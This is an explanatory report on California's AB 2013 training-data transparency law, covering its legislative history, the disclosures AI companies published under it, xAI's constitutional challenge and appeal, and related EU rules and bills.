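AB 2013 sets no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that enforcement would "likely occur" through California's Unfair Competition Law.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, and California courts generally treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. The law can therefore provide a remedy when the other statute has none. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2013 does not specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a missing summary is one violation or many.

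A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice, and can obtain an injunction or restitution but not damages. Most people with a grievance about training data would have difficulty proving such a loss. A novelist, for example, would have to show that she lost money because a developer failed to make the required disclosure, not just because it copied her work.

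The Chamber's letter asked Irwin to expressly rule out private lawsuits. Staff replied that bills usually permit or require actions and do not "laboriously outline actions that are not meant to be taken". The final law does not include the ban the industry wanted, but it does not itself create a private right to sue.

A related bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 3204, would have required organisations that trained AI on personal information to register with the California Privacy Protection Agency and pay a fee. Staff considered the two bills compatible, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines the cost of legislation, did not advance AB 3204. AB 2013 never went to that committee because it created no work for an agency and the legislature classed it as having no fiscal effect. This may have helped it pass, although Irwin is not on record as saying that she left out an enforcer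 for that reason.

### The votes and the signature

The bill gained support as its requirements shrank. The official history on CalMatters gives these votes:

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 1 |
| May 20 | Full Assembly | 56 | 8 |
| June 25 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 10 | 1 |
| August 26 | Full Senate | 38 | 0 |
| August 27 | Full Assembly, on the Senate's amendments | 75 | 0 |

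Joe Patterson said in April that the amendments were going in the right direction, but he voted against the bill in May. By August, nobody was voting against it. Assembly staff recorded the Senate vote as 39–0, but the official history lists it as 38–0.

Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* (2024), he signed 17 AI bills within about a month but vetoed the safety bill SB 1047. This is consistent with a preference for narrower measures, but the official history of AB 2013 gives no reason for his signature, and the Transparency Coalition's announcement of the signing did not quote him.

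### Who shaped the text

The clearest evidence of outside influence concerns the bill's opponents. At the April hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce thanked Irwin's staff for considering amendments and said the industry hoped to send some "very soon". Dylan Hoffman of TechNet also thanked Irwin for working with the industry associations. Over the next four months the bill changed on three of the subjects in the Chamber's letter: its scope, the definition of a developer and the treatment of older systems. These changes followed written requests, but none of the published analyses attributes their wording to the industry.

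The Transparency Coalition says it suggested ways to strengthen and clarify the bill. This is harder to check, because neither the coalition nor the legislative record links the group to a particular provision. In the coalition's *Big win for AI transparency* (2024), Eleveld said it had "partnered closely" with Irwin and her team, and Irwin's choice of him as primary witness makes a working relationship plausible.

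If the coalition strengthened the bill, it most likely did so through the April 22 amendments, the only ones that mainly added duties. Eleveld's testimony eight days later only weakly supports this, because three of the four disclosures he singled out had been in the bill since January, and only the one about personal information was new in April. The coalition might also have influenced the January text, since it reportedly had contacts in the legislature from 2023.

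The coalition accepted the weaker final text as a victory. Eleveld called the required disclosure "a simple data nutrition label", the same comparison Todd O'Boyle had used in June for a milder alternative to the bill.

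## Company disclosures, the xAI lawsuit and the coalition's later work

Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition had described the disclosure required by AB 2013 as a simple data nutrition label. Companies posted their disclosures around January 1, 2026, and some were brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public generative AI systems in fewer than 300 words. Google also wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Ads and Search to Gemini, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Anthropic answered item by item, as did Inflection AI, a smaller developer, whose *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists its data sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". xAI also posted a summary, although it had sued to overturn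 the law.

### How the answers compare with the law

Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compared the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures and found that neither company had identified a specific dataset. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* quoted much of Anthropic's text and checked it against the statute.

| Required item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
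| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users and human trainers | A web crawler, commercial providers, users who opted in |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preference data, safety and adversarial data |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected"; some is in the public domain | May include material under others' rights; some is in the public domain |
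| Purchased or licensed | Data from partners, with no mention of purchase or licence | Data from commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | May include it | May include it, "incidentally" |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include it | May include it, if the web pages or acquired datasets do |
| Cleaning | Processing to improve performance and accuracy | Tools to obscure sensitive data |
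| Collection period | About 2018 to the present | Refers readers to each model's documentation |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's disclosure is the more detailed of the two, but only OpenAI answered the questions about dates. Johnston followed Anthropic's reference to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, then its newest public model, and found no collection period or date of first use. OpenAI's single date, 2021, is not much more useful. The company released GPT-3 in 2020, so the date presumably refers only to the systems that AB 2013 covers, and it does not show when OpenAI first used the datasets behind a model it released in 2026.

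Both companies measured their data in tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The law allows general ranges, but Anthropic's "billions" is probably too low. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Johnston estimated that Anthropic's figure was too low by four to six orders of magnitude. The lower end of his estimate is easier to defend, since 15 trillion is about four orders of magnitude more than one billion.

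Six of the twelve items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the datasets include personal information. Goodwin's lawyers thought that the companies had applied the "high-level summary" standard to each item separately. That standard can justify leaving out detail, but not answering a yes-or-no question with "may". Goodwin attributed the vagueness about copyright to the difficulty of verifying the status of material from public sources. That would be a good reason not to say how much of the data is protected, but the law requires companies to say only whether the datasets include any protected data, and a company that crawls the web can hardly doubt that they do. Google was more direct about people's data, writing that some of its datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", although "and/or" combines two items that the law lists separately.

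Johnston also believes that Anthropic left out at least one major source. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, yet its disclosure does not mention scanned books. Anthropic might reply that a bookseller is a commercial provider, but few readers would guess that from the text. The disclosure also does not mention the pirated book collections revealed in litigation that led to a $1.5 billion settlement. AB 2013 covers only data used to develop a system, so Anthropic would not have to mention pirated copies that it stored but never used for training. If it did train on any of them, the phrase "may include" understates that use.

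Johnston's headline claim is that Anthropic's disclosure was almost certainly AI-generated. A detection program called Pangram classified the whole document that way, and he put the chance that this was right at about 99.99% because the program's maker claims only one false alarm in 10,000. This is a mistake, because the chance also depends on how common AI-written disclosures are. The disclosure's missing dates are stronger evidence and matter more, because they are missing whether or not AI wrote it.

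Shen and colleagues conducted their case study of only three companies when the law was just weeks old. They concluded that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train their models. They blamed the law's design as well as the companies. They classify AB 2013 as requiring only documentation about data. A copyright owner who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs what they call membership access, a yes-or-no answer about that book, which even full compliance with AB 2013 would not provide.

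Outsiders also have few ways to check the documentation. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request, so failing to extract a book from a chatbot does not prove that the developer left it out of the training data. A model contains no trace of whether someone consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expected that complaints might have to come from people who already know the facts, such as data workers and vendors.

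As of January 2026, the attorney general had not begun enforcement or issued guidance on how detailed a summary must be, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). California's Justice Department had already requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The legislature has barely changed the law. A 2025 housekeeping act, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, reenacted the section with all twelve disclosures and all three exemptions.

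### xAI's three constitutional claims

On December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. The company, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked the court to declare that AB 2013 violates the US Constitution and to permanently block its enforcement, according to Goodwin (2026).

xAI's first claim is that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court has recognised that a trade secret can be property. In the complaint, which Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quoted, xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It gave the example of a dataset that xAI was using and OpenAI was not. If OpenAI found out, it would almost certainly acquire the dataset too, and vice versa, as PPC Land summarised the argument.

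This claim restates the 2024 trade-secret objection in constitutional terms, and AB 2013's coverage of older systems gives it new strength. Sokhansanj explained that a taking depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers systems released as far back as 2022, more than two years before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, so some developers built their datasets with no warning that they would have to describe them. The law also doesn't let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as SB 53, a later California law on AI safety, does.

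The weakness in xAI's case is that it must show that AB 2013 requires it to reveal a secret. OpenAI would learn of the dataset in xAI's example only if xAI named it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named any datasets in their summaries. Sokhansanj thought that if the attorney general accepted such general summaries, xAI would have to explain why its own would do more damage than its competitors'.

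xAI's second claim is that California is violating the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely. The Supreme Court case *Zauderer* set a test that is much easier for a state to meet, and it generally lets governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information".

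xAI offered several reasons why *Zauderer* should not apply. It pointed to the exemptions for security and defence systems as evidence that the law discriminates by content, which Sokhansanj considered a weak argument. It also suggested that concern about bias in AI had partly motivated the law, making the disclosures politically controversial. Jacqui Irwin did raise bias when she explained the bill, but none of the twelve items asks about it. xAI's broadest argument would confine *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warned that this could threaten ordinary disclosure rules in finance, environmental protection and health.

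Finally, xAI claims that AB 2013 is too vague for a developer to know what it must publish. The law does not define a high-level summary, a dataset or a data point, and its list of disclosures is open-ended. This claim is in tension with xAI's first, because a company that cannot tell what a law requires will have trouble proving that it requires disclosing a trade secret. But both claims could be true for a developer that posts a general summary and then learns from the attorney general that it should have posted more.

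### The judge's refusal to block the law

xAI also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. Some accounts, including Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), date the order to Thursday, March 5. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) carries a time stamp of 23:28 GMT on March 4.

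Bernal found that xAI had standing to sue but had not shown that it was likely to succeed on any of the three claims, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports the law. Bloomberg Law quoted the judge's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". The lack of specifics was a serious problem for the takings claim in particular, because whether a company's information is a trade secret depends on the facts about that information.

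On the speech claim, Popular AI reported that Bernal treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is harder for a state to pass than *Zauderer* but easier than strict scrutiny. He declined to block the law even though this test was stricter than the one California's lawyers wanted.

MLex quoted Bernal as writing that xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". That was not enough, because the company needed to show that success was likely. The law firm Jones Walker made the same distinction when it wrote that the court "was not blessing the law's constitutionality". California's Justice Department nevertheless celebrated a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

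### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Bernal paused his own case. In its September reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. That is more plausible than its claim about a named dataset, at least for an unusual source. A statement that a developer crawls the public web would not surprise anyone.

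California answered that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare systems and judge where bias or limitations might come from. Its lawyers also said xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the lawyers told the court the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

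These two defences are in tension. A more general summary is less likely to reveal a trade secret, but it is also less useful to anyone comparing Grok with ChatGPT. The companies' vague disclosures therefore help California against the takings claim but weaken its defence against the speech claim.

Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is a notable ally because it focuses on free speech, the basis of xAI's claim. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The institute argued that, under this test, AB 2013 informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

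Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed another brief, supported by 18 organisations and nine scholars. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, its lawyers Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) warned that an xAI victory would become a "roadmap" for challenging other AI transparency laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They also cited the child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, although a high-level summary would not have exposed it. CAIDP argued that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed material that could help someone make weapons. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, so a summary might mention such filtering, but Johnston criticised the law for not addressing dangerous material directly.

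The Ninth Circuit heard oral argument on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and developers still had to publish their summaries. The ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, unless the judges choose to say more about the constitutional questions.

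### Templates, other states and AB 412

The Transparency Coalition went on to work on a template for data disclosures, similar bills in other states, and AB 412, a California bill on copyrighted training data. AB 2013 prescribes no format, so developers do not have to use the template.

The European Union does prescribe a form, for providers of general-purpose AI models. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 of the resulting entries, from nine providers. Their answers about sources differed. Meta, OpenAI and xAI each reported using all six kinds of source on the form, while Bria, which makes image generators, reported only licensed data. The answers about size were much less informative. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) both fell into the top band, which starts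 at 10 trillion tokens of text and has no upper limit.

Google answered only three of the six source questions on the European form, and Microsoft sometimes wrote prose instead of answering yes or no. Still, the European summaries describe particular models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and its later releases, whereas the company's California page covers everything it offers.

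In its European summary for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI reported using images from the social network X and anonymised workflow data from Cursor, a coding tool. This disclosure weakens xAI's argument that revealing even some of its sources is dangerous, but perhaps only slightly, because a rival cannot collect Cursor's workflow data by crawling the web.

AB 412 addressed whether a developer had used a particular novelist's or illustrator's work, a question AB 2013 leaves open. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025 and had amended it four times by April 21, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025). Jai Jaisimha argued that tracking the origin of content is routine data engineering, while opponents called the bill unworkable.

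They are partly talking about different tasks. A developer can record the web address or supplier of each file when it acquires it, which is the kind of bookkeeping Jaisimha had in mind. Identifying every work inside those files is harder, because a novel may appear as a complete copy, a chapter on a fan site or an unauthorised translation. Shen and colleagues, who did not discuss AB 412, pointed out that a simple text search would miss paraphrases and translations. They also described experiments in which a model completed passages word for word without having trained on those exact passages, so an author who finds her sentences in a chatbot's output has not necessarily proved that the developer copied them. A workable duty would need to specify what counts as using a work. It could, for instance, cover complete copies but not scattered quotations.

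OpenAI opposed the idea on other grounds. Wu (2025) reported in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that in December 2025 its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training dataset. Gray said that AI companies were working more with copyright holders and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. But the Associated Press already knows that OpenAI licensed its articles. The contract doesn't help writers whom no developer has approached, who would most need to know whether their work was used.
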